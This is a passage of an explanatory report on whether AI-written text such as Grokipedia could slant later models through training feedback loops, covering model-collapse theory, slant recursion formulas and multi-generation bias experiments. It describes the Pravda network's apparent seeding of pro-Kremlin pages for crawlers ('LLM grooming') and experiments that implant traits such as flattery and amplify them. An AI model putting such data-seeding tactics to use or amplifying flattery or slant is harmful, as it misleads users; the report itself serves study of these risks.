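The European Union has a similar requirement, and xAI has complied with it. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* says the summary reports using all six categories of source in the EU's template, including synthetic data. An update for Grok 4.6 says that the training data include "internally generated data", which could mean Grokipedia, rewritten Wikipedia pages or something unrelated, such as programming exercises.

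Even if xAI trained Grok 4.5 on Grokipedia, one pass through the encyclopedia would supply at most about 0.3% of the model's training text. This estimate uses the average of 3,942 words per article in Law's random sample of 100,000 articles. Musk's plan to rewrite books and other websites could produce far more synthetic text than Grokipedia contains.

### Deliberate seeding and the Pravda network

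People can also publish slanted pages for AI systems to find. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites had few human visitors and were awkward to use, the nonprofit suspected they were meant for web crawlers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

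NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea a month later. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some prompts were neutral questions, but others assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it, so the overall figure is probably higher than the rate for ordinary questions. The test didn't show whether the chatbots had learned the claims in training or found them by searching.

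Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that gaps in search results were the better explanation. A data void is a subject with few reliable pages, so a search returns whatever else exists. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. In most answers that mentioned these sites, the chatbot warned that the material was unverified or disputed.

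A model that learned the claims in training should repeat them even with web search switched off. If data voids are the cause instead, the claims should appear mainly in answers about obscure subjects and become rarer once reliable pages are available. In the Guardian's tests, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects but not on those where Grokipedia's errors were well known, which looks more like the effect of data voids.

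Chinese state media influenced models through training in Waight and colleagues' experiment, and Pravda articles could still do the same to later models, perhaps in languages with little other text. The evidence for data voids does not rule this out. But retrieval is the simpler explanation for the chatbot answers seen so far, and publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects would probably help more than removing old articles from training data.

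### AI-written text in Wikipedia

Wikipedia could also pass on slanted AI text, and it would have more influence than an ordinary website because chatbots cite it often and developers treat it as high-quality training data. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two AI detectors on new articles from August 2024. They set the detectors to flag 1% of articles written before ChatGPT, presumably all in error. At that setting, the detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of new German, French and Italian ones.

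Around one in five of the flagged English articles could therefore have been flagged by mistake, although the detectors may also have missed some AI text. The flagged articles tended to be lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side in a controversy. The study covered only new articles, so the share of AI text in Wikipedia as a whole was probably far lower. The figure is also more than two years old.

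In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for light copy-editing and translation. DiResta and Robertson summarize Wikipedia's position in August as blocking AI submissions. Partly because of circular sourcing, editors have also deprecated Grokipedia as a source, which means they strongly discourage citing it.

These rules are hard to enforce when the origin of a claim is hidden. An editor could get a claim from a chatbot that had retrieved it from Grokipedia, reword it and cite a blog that repeats it. Other editors might still challenge the claim, but AI may reduce their number. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*, warns that AI tools are taking Wikipedia's audience as well as its content, and Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers. If a slanted claim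 did survive, Grok could later find it in Wikipedia and treat it as support for the same claim in Grokipedia.

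## What the theory of model collapse predicts about slant

A slanted sentence that is crawled, used in training and repeated in a model's answer can be crawled again and used to train later models. The best-known theory of such loops is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose variety and accuracy over generations. The theory predicts that minority views will disappear, but not that the remaining text will move left or right, so a shift in either direction needs a separate explanation.

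### Refitting a model to its own output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rarest examples in the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They trace collapse to three kinds of error: a finite sample misses rare cases, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may fail to find the best fit. The first is the main one and is enough to cause collapse on its own.

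As a simple example, suppose each article on a subject has a slant score, and the scores follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A model learns only the mean and variance of n articles. It then writes n new articles, with scores drawn from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, and the next model trains only on those.

The model estimates the variance by averaging the squared distances of the n scores from their own mean, x̄, because it doesn't know μ. For any sample:

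Σ(x − x̄)² = Σ(x − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

Over many samples, the first term on the right averages nσ². The second averages σ², because the mean of n independent scores has a variance of σ²/n. The left side therefore averages (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

The expected variance shrinks by the same fraction in every generation. With n = 100, after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

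Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance falls to zero even when they divide by n − 1 instead of n, a standard correction that keeps the expected variance constant. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves only 75% of the original. With n = 100, the median chain of models would keep about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while a minority of chains with high variance would keep the average unchanged.

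The mean, by contrast, is as likely to move right as left in each generation. In the version that divides by n, it typically ends up about 0.8σ from where it started after 100 generations, which is a large shift. But because the direction is random, the average slant across many chains started from the same articles would not change.

The same thing happens when a model chooses between two framings. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally's *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) analyses a model that uses each option exactly as often as its training sample did. Random sampling changes the shares a little in each generation until one option disappears permanently. Each option's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

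Suppose human writers use a conservative framing in 20% of passages on each of 1,000 unrelated topics. After enough generations, that framing would be the only one left on about 200 topics and would have vanished from the other 800. The average across all topics would still be about 20%, so collapse could make every article in an encyclopedia one-sided without changing the encyclopedia's overall lean.

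Rare views go first. Suresh and colleagues show that if an item appears c times in the original data, its chance of surviving k generations is at least:

1 − e^(−c/k)

A view that appears 10 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten generations, while one that appears 1,000 times is almost certain to survive. A small party's position or a dissident's account of a trial is more likely to disappear than the standard arguments of either large party.

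### Keeping the human text

All of these results assume that each generation's text replaces everything before it. On the real web, old pages mostly stay where they are. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compares the two cases mathematically, using a series of simple linear models that each learn from data with random noise. If E is the error of the first model, the error after t generations is:

- with replacement: E × t
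- with accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if new text replaces the old, and 1.63 times if it accumulates. The error grows less with accumulation because the i-th batch of text makes up only 1/i of the corpus when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error.

More data alone does not keep the error bounded. If each generation produces a larger synthetic corpus but discards the human text, the terms in the sum become 1/i instead of 1/i². The error reaches about 5.2 times the original after 100 generations and continues to grow, though more and more slowly.

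Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, did the same for the Gaussian. When the data accumulate, the expected variance levels off at:

σ² × sin(π/√n) ÷ (π/√n)

For n = 100, about 98% of the original variance remains when data accumulate, compared with 37% after 100 generations, and falling, when each generation's data replace the last. With accumulation, the mean typically ends up only 0.13σ from its starting point, however many generations there are.

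A developer may not be able to afford to train on all the accumulated data, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested a case in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the growing pool. The error rose further than with full accumulation but seemed to level off. No proof covers this case yet. It may be the closest of the three to what developers do, although their training sets have also been growing.

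### What counts as collapse

Much of the argument over how serious collapse is comes from people using the word differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In three, collapse is an increase in error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic one, or one without limit. In four others, it is a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare examples, the merging of distinct groups, or the appearance of things absent from the original data. In the last, it is a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

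Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition used. In one experiment on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* treats the same result as evidence that collapse was avoidable, because the error stopped rising.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that, in their version of the Gaussian example, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit while the variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the growing distance comes entirely from the wandering mean and not, as a reader might assume, from the shrinking variance.

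They conclude that a catastrophic loss of quality is unlikely, because developers keep their human data and are adding more and better data. Using a simple model of total collapse, they estimate that developers could train trillions of AI models before noticing it. They still expect some rare material to disappear, but don't know how much or how quickly.

Other findings are less reassuring. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a result called strong model collapse, in which a model can stop improving as its training data grow if only 0.1% of the data is synthetic. This result and the more optimistic ones could both be true of the same model, because its error can stop falling without growing indefinitely.

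None of the eight definitions of model collapse is specifically about slant in one direction. Slant would raise the error slightly, so it would count as collapse under the strictest definition. But a model could write varied, fluent text that is consistently somewhat further to the right than its sources. Research showing that collapse is avoidable is therefore not evidence that slant will stay small.

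### A lean that every generation adds to

Suppose that each model writes text that leans further to one side than its training data by a fixed amount, δ. This could come from post-training, from an operator's instructions or from the way the model chooses its words. Let h be the average slant of human text, and s(t) the slant of the training corpus in generation t. If the synthetic share α stays constant, then:

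s(t+1) = (1 − α) × h + α × (s(t) + δ)

The first part is the human text, and the second is what the last model wrote. To find where the slant settles, set s(t+1) and s(t) to the same value, s:

s = h + αδ ÷ (1 − α)

The remaining distance to this value shrinks by a factor of α in each generation. The following table uses δ = 0.1 and a corpus that starts with the same slant as the human text. Koch and Posztos found an average shift of about 0.125 for Republican politicians on a scale from −1 to +1, so 0.1 is a substantial lean. Their figure doesn't measure δ, though, because it compares two encyclopedias rather than a model's writing with its training data.

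| Synthetic share (α) | Corpus, after 1 generation | Corpus, after 10 generations | Corpus, in the long run | Models' own writing, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.105 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | +0.09 | +0.59 | +0.9 | +1.0 |

All the figures are distances from the slant of human text. With a synthetic share of 5%, the models' writing leans by little more than δ, the amount each model adds. At 50%, the lean is twice δ. At 90%, it is ten times δ, which would cover half of the scale. A lean that large is not realistic, since δ would presumably shrink as the text approached the end of the scale, but it shows how sensitive the outcome is to the last few percentage points of human text.

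Visokay and colleagues put the share of crawled pages with AI text at 24%. This is only a rough guide to α, but if α were 0.24, the corpus would settle about 0.03 away from human text. The share of AI text about an obscure subject could be much higher. If models wrote 90% of the text about a county official, and later models kept rewriting it, the bottom row would apply to the text about her even if the rest of the corpus were mostly human.

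The formula also assumes that people's own writing stays the same. If people pick up phrases from chatbots, h moves too. Suppose human writers move a fraction b of the way from their original slant towards that of the corpus. The long-run rise then becomes:

αδ ÷ [(1 − α) × (1 − b)]

If b were 0.5, the rise would double. A filter that removed every machine-written page would not remove this part of the effect, because it would come from text that people wrote.

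### An encyclopedia that stays the same

A fixed encyclopedia has a much weaker effect. If a model writes it once, with a slant of e, and it makes up a share w of every later corpus, it shifts the slant of each corpus by w × (e − h), where h is the slant of the other text. The shift is the same for the tenth model as for the first. An encyclopedia that makes up 0.3% of the corpus and leans 0.125 to the right of the other text shifts the corpus by about 0.0004.

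A slanted encyclopedia has a larger effect on later models if models trained on it write web pages that become training data in turn. This feedback multiplies the encyclopedia's original effect by 1 ÷ (1 − α), where α is the synthetic share of the training data, so a share of 50% would double it. The effect stops growing once it reaches that multiple, because nothing adds new slant to the encyclopedia itself.

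Grokipedia is between the two cases, because Grok rewrote many of its articles in March 2026. A rewrite compounds the slant only if it builds on the old text, either because Grok had trained on that text or because it used it as a source. If Grok started again from Wikipedia and the same web pages, it would add roughly the same slant as before. Koch and Posztos found the slant nearly unchanged after the rewrite, which fits the second possibility better, although one rewrite is too few to show a trend.

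### The limit on amplification

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a more general version of the same result. In their setting, the web gains m new examples from people and k from the latest model in each round, and each new model trains on everything so far. They require the model's average bias to stay within δ of the bias in its training data, a property they call consistent calibration. The bias of the model's output then never differs from that of the original human data by more than:

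(m + k) ÷ m × δ

Since the synthetic share of the new text is α = k ÷ (m + k), this equals δ ÷ (1 − α), which matches the last column of the table exactly. The recursion raises the corpus's slant by αδ ÷ (1 − α), and the model adds another δ when it writes, for a total of δ ÷ (1 − α). The recursion is therefore the worst case the theorem allows, in which every model errs by the full δ in the same direction. If some models leaned left and others right, the total would be smaller.

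The limit depends on new human text. If people stopped writing, m would be zero and the formula would give no limit at all. Keeping the old human text would not replace it. Suppose each generation adds one equal batch of synthetic text to a fixed human corpus, as in the accumulation case. The lean of the t-th model's writing relative to the human text would be:

δ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)

This sum has no upper limit, though it grows very slowly and reaches only 5.2δ after 100 generations. Accumulation holds random errors below a fixed limit because they partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up. The usual reply to fears of collapse, that developers will keep their human data, is therefore a weaker answer to fears about slant.

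Taori and Hashimoto's theorem also assumes that the questions put to the model stay the same and only its answers change. In an AI-written encyclopedia, the choice of subjects can change too. If many new articles were about one party's scandals, the lean could grow in a way the theorem doesn't cover.

How a model picks its words has a large effect on δ. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female health workers who could be either nurses or doctors, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always gives the most likely label will call all of them nurses. A model that samples labels as often as they occur in the data will call two thirds of them nurses, leaving the proportion unchanged.

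The same applies to political phrases. If 60% of the text about a politician says "anti-abortion" and 40% says "pro-life", a model that always takes the likelier phrase will never write "pro-life". This pushes each article towards whichever framing is already more common for its subject. For many conservative politicians, that may be their supporters' wording. Articles would then spread further apart politically instead of all shifting to one side, which resembles the pattern that Koch and Posztos found in biographies of members of Congress. Nobody has shown that this kind of word choice caused that pattern.

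### Selection between framings

Slant can also grow without any model adding it, if people or programs keep one framing more often than the other. For example, a quality classifier may score one version slightly higher, a search engine may rank it first, or users may paste the answers they agree with into their own posts.

Suppose models write two framings equally often, and the first is 1.1 times as likely to be kept for the next round of training. Each generation multiplies the odds of the first framing by 1.1:

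odds after t generations = starting odds × 1.1ᵗ

If two framings start from an even split and the first has a 10% advantage in each generation, its odds after ten generations are 2.59 to 1, a share of about 72%. Its share is 87% after 20 generations and more than 99% after 50. The advantage would be hard to notice in any single generation, since the first moves the share only from 50% to 52.4%.

Human text also limits the effect of selection. If half of every corpus is human text split evenly between the framings, and selection affects only the synthetic half, the favoured framing settles at about 52%. In the short run, selection works much like δ, and whether its effect accumulates also depends on the synthetic share of the corpus.

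Researchers have studied curated self-training, in which people choose the outputs they prefer and the next model learns from those. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that this process optimizes for what people prefer. It would therefore favor clear or accurate text if people prefer that, but it would increase slant if they prefer text that flatters their own side.

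*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an experiment with small pictures in which airplanes were the preferred category. The model generated more airplanes with each round of retraining. Mixing in real pictures pulled the output back towards the original proportions, but a limited amount of real data was not enough when some of the choices between pictures came from an attacker trying to mislead the model. The influence of an organized group promoting slanted answers might be similarly hard to offset with real data, although choosing between pictures is very different from choosing between accounts of a political dispute.

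*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people come to like what generative models show them. If training uses only text or images that users have picked from the models' output, an option with an early advantage eventually takes over. If training also includes enough outside reference data, the system settles into the same stable mixture of options wherever it started. The first case is worrying for subjects that an AI-written encyclopedia covers before anyone else does, because the encyclopedia's framing would have the early advantage.

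### Drift towards the learner's own lean

The recursion treats δ as constant, so a model would push its text to the right by the same amount whether its training data leaned left or right. Iterated learning, a theory from the study of how languages evolve, suggests otherwise. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes the basic set-up as a chain in which each learner teaches the next. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used such chains as early as 1932 to expose hidden biases in people. The output of a long chain reveals more about the learners than about the original message.

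The standard version uses Bayesian learners, who combine the evidence they see with a prior, meaning what they expected beforehand. Suppose a learner reads n passages, a share p of which say "pro-life". Its prior has the same influence as v further passages, a share r of which say "pro-life". On average, the share in its own writing is:

new share = (n × p + v × r) ÷ (n + v)

With n = 90 and v = 10, each generation moves 10% of the way from its training text towards the prior. If r is 70% and the original text used the phrase 30% of the time, the share rises to 56% after ten generations and approaches 70% after fifty. A chain that started at 90% would also fall towards 70%, because the original text affects only how long the chain takes to get there.

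*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this theory to language models, treating a model's built-in tendencies as the prior. It cites a proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies these tendencies if learning from examples in the input works approximately like Bayesian inference. That condition is significant because neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out. The tendencies are also mostly non-political, such as a preference for frequent and simple wording. A political prior would have to come from somewhere else, such as the base model's pretraining or the company's post-training.

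If the theory applies, an encyclopedia's slant matters less in the long run than the leanings of the models trained on it. Grokipedia might move the next generation of models to the right, but if most models have a left-leaning prior, later generations would drift back to the left. Text on the web comes from many companies' models, so they would drift towards some mixture of those models' leanings.

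Human text would again limit the drift. Suppose each model moves a fraction c of the way from the slant of its training data towards its own preferred slant, r. Replacing the constant δ in the recursion with c × (r − s) gives a new long-run value:

s = [(1 − α) × h + αc × r] ÷ [(1 − α) + αc]

The corpus's final slant is a weighted average of the human slant, h, and the model's preferred slant, r, so the corpus can never lean further than the more extreme of the two. With c = 0.1, it ends up 9% of the way from h to r when α is 0.5, and 47% of the way when α is 0.9.

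An experiment could distinguish the two versions by starting one chain of models from left-leaning text and another from right-leaning text. With a constant δ, both chains would move in the same direction by the same amount. With a prior, they would move towards each other if the prior lay between them. Real models may follow neither version exactly. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that whether a political lean grew, shrank or reversed depended on the lean of the human text.

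## What experiments over several generations found

Researchers have tested the loop on a small scale by finetuning models (training an existing model further on a modest amount of text). In these experiments, bias has grown, shrunk or stabilized, depending on the set-up.

### A rightward drift in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) finetuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 US news articles published from 2012 to 2018, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model write 1,518 articles and trained the next model only on those, repeating the process for ten generations. To write an article, a model received the headline and then successive 64-token pieces of the human original, and added 64 tokens after each. The human articles guided the topics in every generation, but only the models' words went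 into the next model's training data.

A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection measured the slant. GPT-2's articles leaned right even before finetuning. The classifier labelled 46.8% of them right-leaning and 47.9% centrist, leaving about 5% left-leaning. The right-leaning share was 53.7% after finetuning on the balanced human articles, rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation, and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so most of the growth came from a decline in left-leaning articles.

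One of the original articles was an NBC News piece on why Donald Trump would find it hard to soften his immigration policy. It referred to "undocumented immigrants", which the first model changed to "illegal immigrants". By the fourth generation, the article had dropped the policy and repeatedly called the president "a man of action". By the tenth, it was largely the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning. The classifier was trained on human journalism, so its scores for text this broken mean little. The earlier generations are better evidence, though even the fourth was repetitive and wrongly stated that Barack Obama had signed Trump's travel ban.

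Human text stopped the right-leaning share from growing. The chain started at 53.7%. In the tenth generation, the share was 41.9% when Wang and colleagues mixed 10% human articles into each round, and 42.7% when they kept all the earlier training data. The slant recursion would predict a smaller effect. If every model added the same push to the right, 10% human text would reduce the growth over ten generations by only about 40%. The share fell instead, so the push can't have been constant.

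### Whether slant grows separately from collapse

Wang and colleagues argue that bias amplification and model collapse have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the other. The first version of *Bias Amplification* reported that keeping human text countered both. A later version added a chain that started from only centrist articles. With 10% human text in each round, the writing stayed readable, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%.

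That rise from one generation to the next is weak evidence for the argument, because the lean never exceeded that of the human articles. All the human articles in this chain were centrist, so a model that imitated them perfectly would have scored 100%. The models may have been getting closer to the human text as they saw more of it.

The other evidence comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues checked which of 9,216 neurons (small computing units in the network) changed in step with the slant, and which changed in step with the quality of the text. They found 3,243 for slant, 1,033 for quality and 389 for both, and took the small overlap as a sign of distinct mechanisms. But two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about the same number by chance:

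3,243 × 1,033 ÷ 9,216 ≈ 364

The overlap counts against a single shared cause. It doesn't show that a separate set of neurons drives each problem.

### Senators' tweets

Kovač and colleagues built chains that were more like the web. Each of the 20 generations began with a fresh base model, picked from four with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The model trained on 4,000 posts from a pool that kept everything earlier models had written and gained new human posts each generation.

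The human posts in the political test were 2021 tweets by US senators. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). The researchers then made five sets of tweets, with the left-wing share ranging from none to all.

Chains fed with strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing tweets moved towards the middle. Chains fed with moderately left-wing tweets moved further left, and those fed with moderately right-wing tweets crossed over to the left. A single tendency could explain all these results, since every chain moved towards a point somewhat to the left of 50. Iterated learning predicts this pattern for models with a mildly left-leaning prior, whereas a constant push in one direction would not produce it.

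Much of the movement came from neutral tweets replacing extreme ones, while the shares of mildly partisan tweets hardly changed. When Kovač and colleagues left out the neutral tweets, the point where the chains settled was further left. They suggest that the models tend both towards neutral text and towards the left. Chains that used the same base model throughout gave similar results, although Falcon3 drifted somewhat further left than the others and Llama 3.2 drifted less.

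Whether a chain counts as "amplifying" or "reversing" a lean depends on the neutral point of the judge, Llama 3.3 70B. If its score of 50 is a little to the right of what most Americans would call neutral, a chain that seems to drift left could be moving toward the centre. The finding that the chains converge is more reliable, because it requires only that they move closer together.

Kovač and colleagues also trained chains on a mixture of Wikipedia paragraphs, Reddit posts and tweets, and had the models write all three. They tested whether properties of the human text, such as its quality and variety, predicted how much quality and variety the models' text lost. In only three of the 21 statistically significant effects did a property of one kind of human text predict losses in another kind of model text. Those three may be due to chance, because the analysis included 72 possible effects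 of this sort, and between three and four of them would be expected to appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

This part of the study didn't measure political lean, but if slant worked the same way, Grokipedia would mainly affect how later models write encyclopedia articles. The state media experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests otherwise, because training on newspaper articles changed a model's answers to questions.

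### Implanted traits that mostly faded

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They used a small set of examples to give a model one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism, cynicism about humanity and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. In most experiments, they then trained a fresh copy of the original model in each round on the previous model's output, with no human text added.

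None of the traits was political. The Nvidia trait comes closest because it is a one-sided view of a question that informed people disagree about.

GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed its trait, from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model. In the experiments most like training on web pages, the models wrote free-standing documents instead of chat answers. Only 12 of these 270 trials showed amplification, and those 12 involved just three traits. In the clearest cases, the trait grew in a 32-billion-parameter model when each round used 30 documents but not when each round used 50.

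The results with chat answers were just as fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. More data made the results steadier, and with enough examples a trait could last for 20 rounds without growing. Roe and colleagues also reran the cases that had shown growth. When they kept the same first model but made new random choices afterwards, growth recurred in 43 of 170 reruns. When they retrained the first model too, it recurred in only one of 170.

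When a trait grew, it usually ruined the writing. The superstitiously optimistic model ended up answering mostly in emojis, which any reader would notice and most filters would probably remove. A slow political drift might be harder to spot, and this experiment could easily have missed one. The 0.125 shift that Koch and Posztos found in Republicans' biographies is about 6% of their scale. A proportionally equal change here would be six points, well short of the 15 needed to count.

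Preference training was the exception. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Roe and colleagues always chose the latest model's answer over the original model's, and kept training the same model from round to round. The traits they tested this way grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to the top of the scale. The answers stayed fairly coherent, though the sentences became very short. When they restarted each round from the original model, nearly all the growth disappeared.

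This method rewards every step away from the original model, so the trait's growth is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that a trait can become extreme while the text stays readable. According to Roe and colleagues, *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024) reported that a bias in answer length grew under similar training.

### Gender gaps in biographies

Gender bias is easier to measure than political slant because researchers can compare how a model treats men and women with the same job. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short professional biographies. The model then went through five rounds of writing new biographies and training on them.

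After each round, the researchers showed the model human-written biographies and had it choose between the person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. They measured the gap in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, combined over 28 professions. The gap was 13.2 percentage points after training on the human text.

| How the model wrote biographies | Each round started from | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 5 |
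|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the first 30 tokens of a human biography | The previous model | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Continuing the first 30 tokens of a human biography | A fresh model | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| From scratch, after seeing three human examples | The previous model | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| From scratch, after seeing three human examples | A fresh model | 16.4 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in line with existing stereotypes. In the first of these runs, the model went from being 9 points less accurate on male nurses than on female nurses to being 43 points less accurate. For attorneys, the gap in men's favour grew from 21 points to 49. The gaps for other professions fluctuated between rounds, so small changes in the combined gap may be noise.

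Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before ordinary measures of quality do. The first round of the run with fresh models and human openings supports this, since the gap rose by more than four points while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed at about 42%. This is better evidence that a bias can grow without collapse than the neuron counts are.

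Their other measure of quality, perplexity, is less convincing. Perplexity is low when a model can easily predict a text. It improved during training, but the researchers calculated it on the same text the model had just trained on, and a model can easily predict its own output.

In a control run, the model trained repeatedly on the human biographies. Its gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points, so the wider gaps came from the synthetic text, not the extra training. But its exam score also fell, to 34.6%, compared with 32.1% in the run whose gap reached 19.4 points. Most of the decline in exam scores therefore came from training repeatedly on a narrow set of biographies.

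### A bias that moved towards a middle level

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse" and had it write 250 new ones. The model then used those to write more, reaching 6,250 in the third round. They never retrained the model. The starting sets of instructions had low, medium or high gender bias.

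The researchers measured the bias in two ways. The first used embeddings to find the share of instructions that were much closer in meaning to examples associated with one gender. The second counted how often a gendered instruction paired a pronoun with a stereotypical job.

| Starting bias | Closeness in meaning, start → round 3 | Stereotypical pairs, start → round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 → 0.109 | 0.200 → 0.342 |
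| Medium | 0.180 → 0.134 | 0.467 → 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 → 0.203 | 0.542 → 0.535 |

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model has its own level of bias, between 0.11 and 0.13 on the measure of meaning, and that its text moves towards this level from either side. The high-bias set was still at 0.203 after three rounds, when the experiment ended, which was too early to confirm this conclusion. The two measures also gave conflicting results for the medium-bias set, which became about a quarter less biased on one and a quarter more biased on the other. Studies of political slant that rely on a single classifier could therefore be misleading.

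The study also tested remedies. Pairing each gendered instruction with a gender-swapped version, such as "male nurse", lowered the bias of a simple program trained on the instructions by 91% on average, but by only 32% for the high-bias set. Removing strongly stereotyped instructions lowered the program's bias score by 43% for the low-bias set but doubled it for the medium-bias set. The score is hard to interpret, because without any remedy it was highest for the set that started with the least bias.

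Swapping would be harder to apply to politics than to gender. An instruction about a nurse still makes sense if the nurse is a man, but changing a politician's party makes a biography false. A developer would instead need two accounts of the same facts, one in each side's words.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the set-ups.

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Each round starts from | Human text in later rounds | Result |
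|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | About 0.1 billion | Not clearly stated | None, 10% or all of it | Lean grew without human text and shrank with it |
| Kovač and colleagues | 1–1.7 billion | Fresh model | New posts every round | Leans converged left of centre |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | 1–32 billion | Fresh model | None | Growth in 12 of 270 trials |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Mainly 4 billion | Previous model | None | Reliable growth |
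| Proskurina and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Both versions tested | Openings or examples only | Wider gap in three of four runs |
| Kattamuri and colleagues | 2 billion | No retraining | None after the first prompts | Mostly moved towards a middle level |

**Continued training** alone is not enough to make a trait grow. It determined whether traits grew in Roe and colleagues' preference experiment, but they found no amplification when they continued training one model on its own documents. In the biography study, continued training produced both the widest and the narrowest final gaps. The narrowest came from a model whose exam score had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would give, so it may have become too poor at the task to show much bias. New models usually train on web crawls during pretraining, which resembles the restarted chains. Repeatedly updating one chatbot on the answers its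 users prefer is closer to the continued training in the preference experiment, where traits grew reliably.

Human text had a clear effect in the GPT-2 experiment, but most of the traits Roe and colleagues studied failed to grow even without it. A high synthetic share may allow a bias to grow, but something else has to cause the growth. The share has a more consistent effect on variety. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) used logic expressions so that they could check every answer. The models' output stayed correct but became less varied. The loss of variety depended on how much of the training data was generated, and fresh data only slowed it. In Kovač and colleagues' chains of ordinary tweets, a synthetic share of 1/16 did almost no harm, and raising the share above about half did no further harm.

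With Wikipedia paragraphs, however, the losses were greatest at intermediate shares of synthetic text, not at the highest ones. Kovač and colleagues suggest that models learn more readily from synthetic text because it matches their existing tendencies. With an even mixture, a model might learn little from the human half and so effectively train on less text. They reproduced the pattern in a simple simulation but didn't test the explanation in language models. If the explanation is right, a synthetic encyclopedia could influence a new model more than in proportion to its share of the corpus.

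The way the models chose their words probably explains part of the growth in slant in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which normally means taking the most likely word at every step. Kovač and colleagues sampled words at random according to a version of the model's probabilities, which keeps more of the minority framings. Rerunning the GPT-2 chain with random sampling would test this explanation and take little compute.

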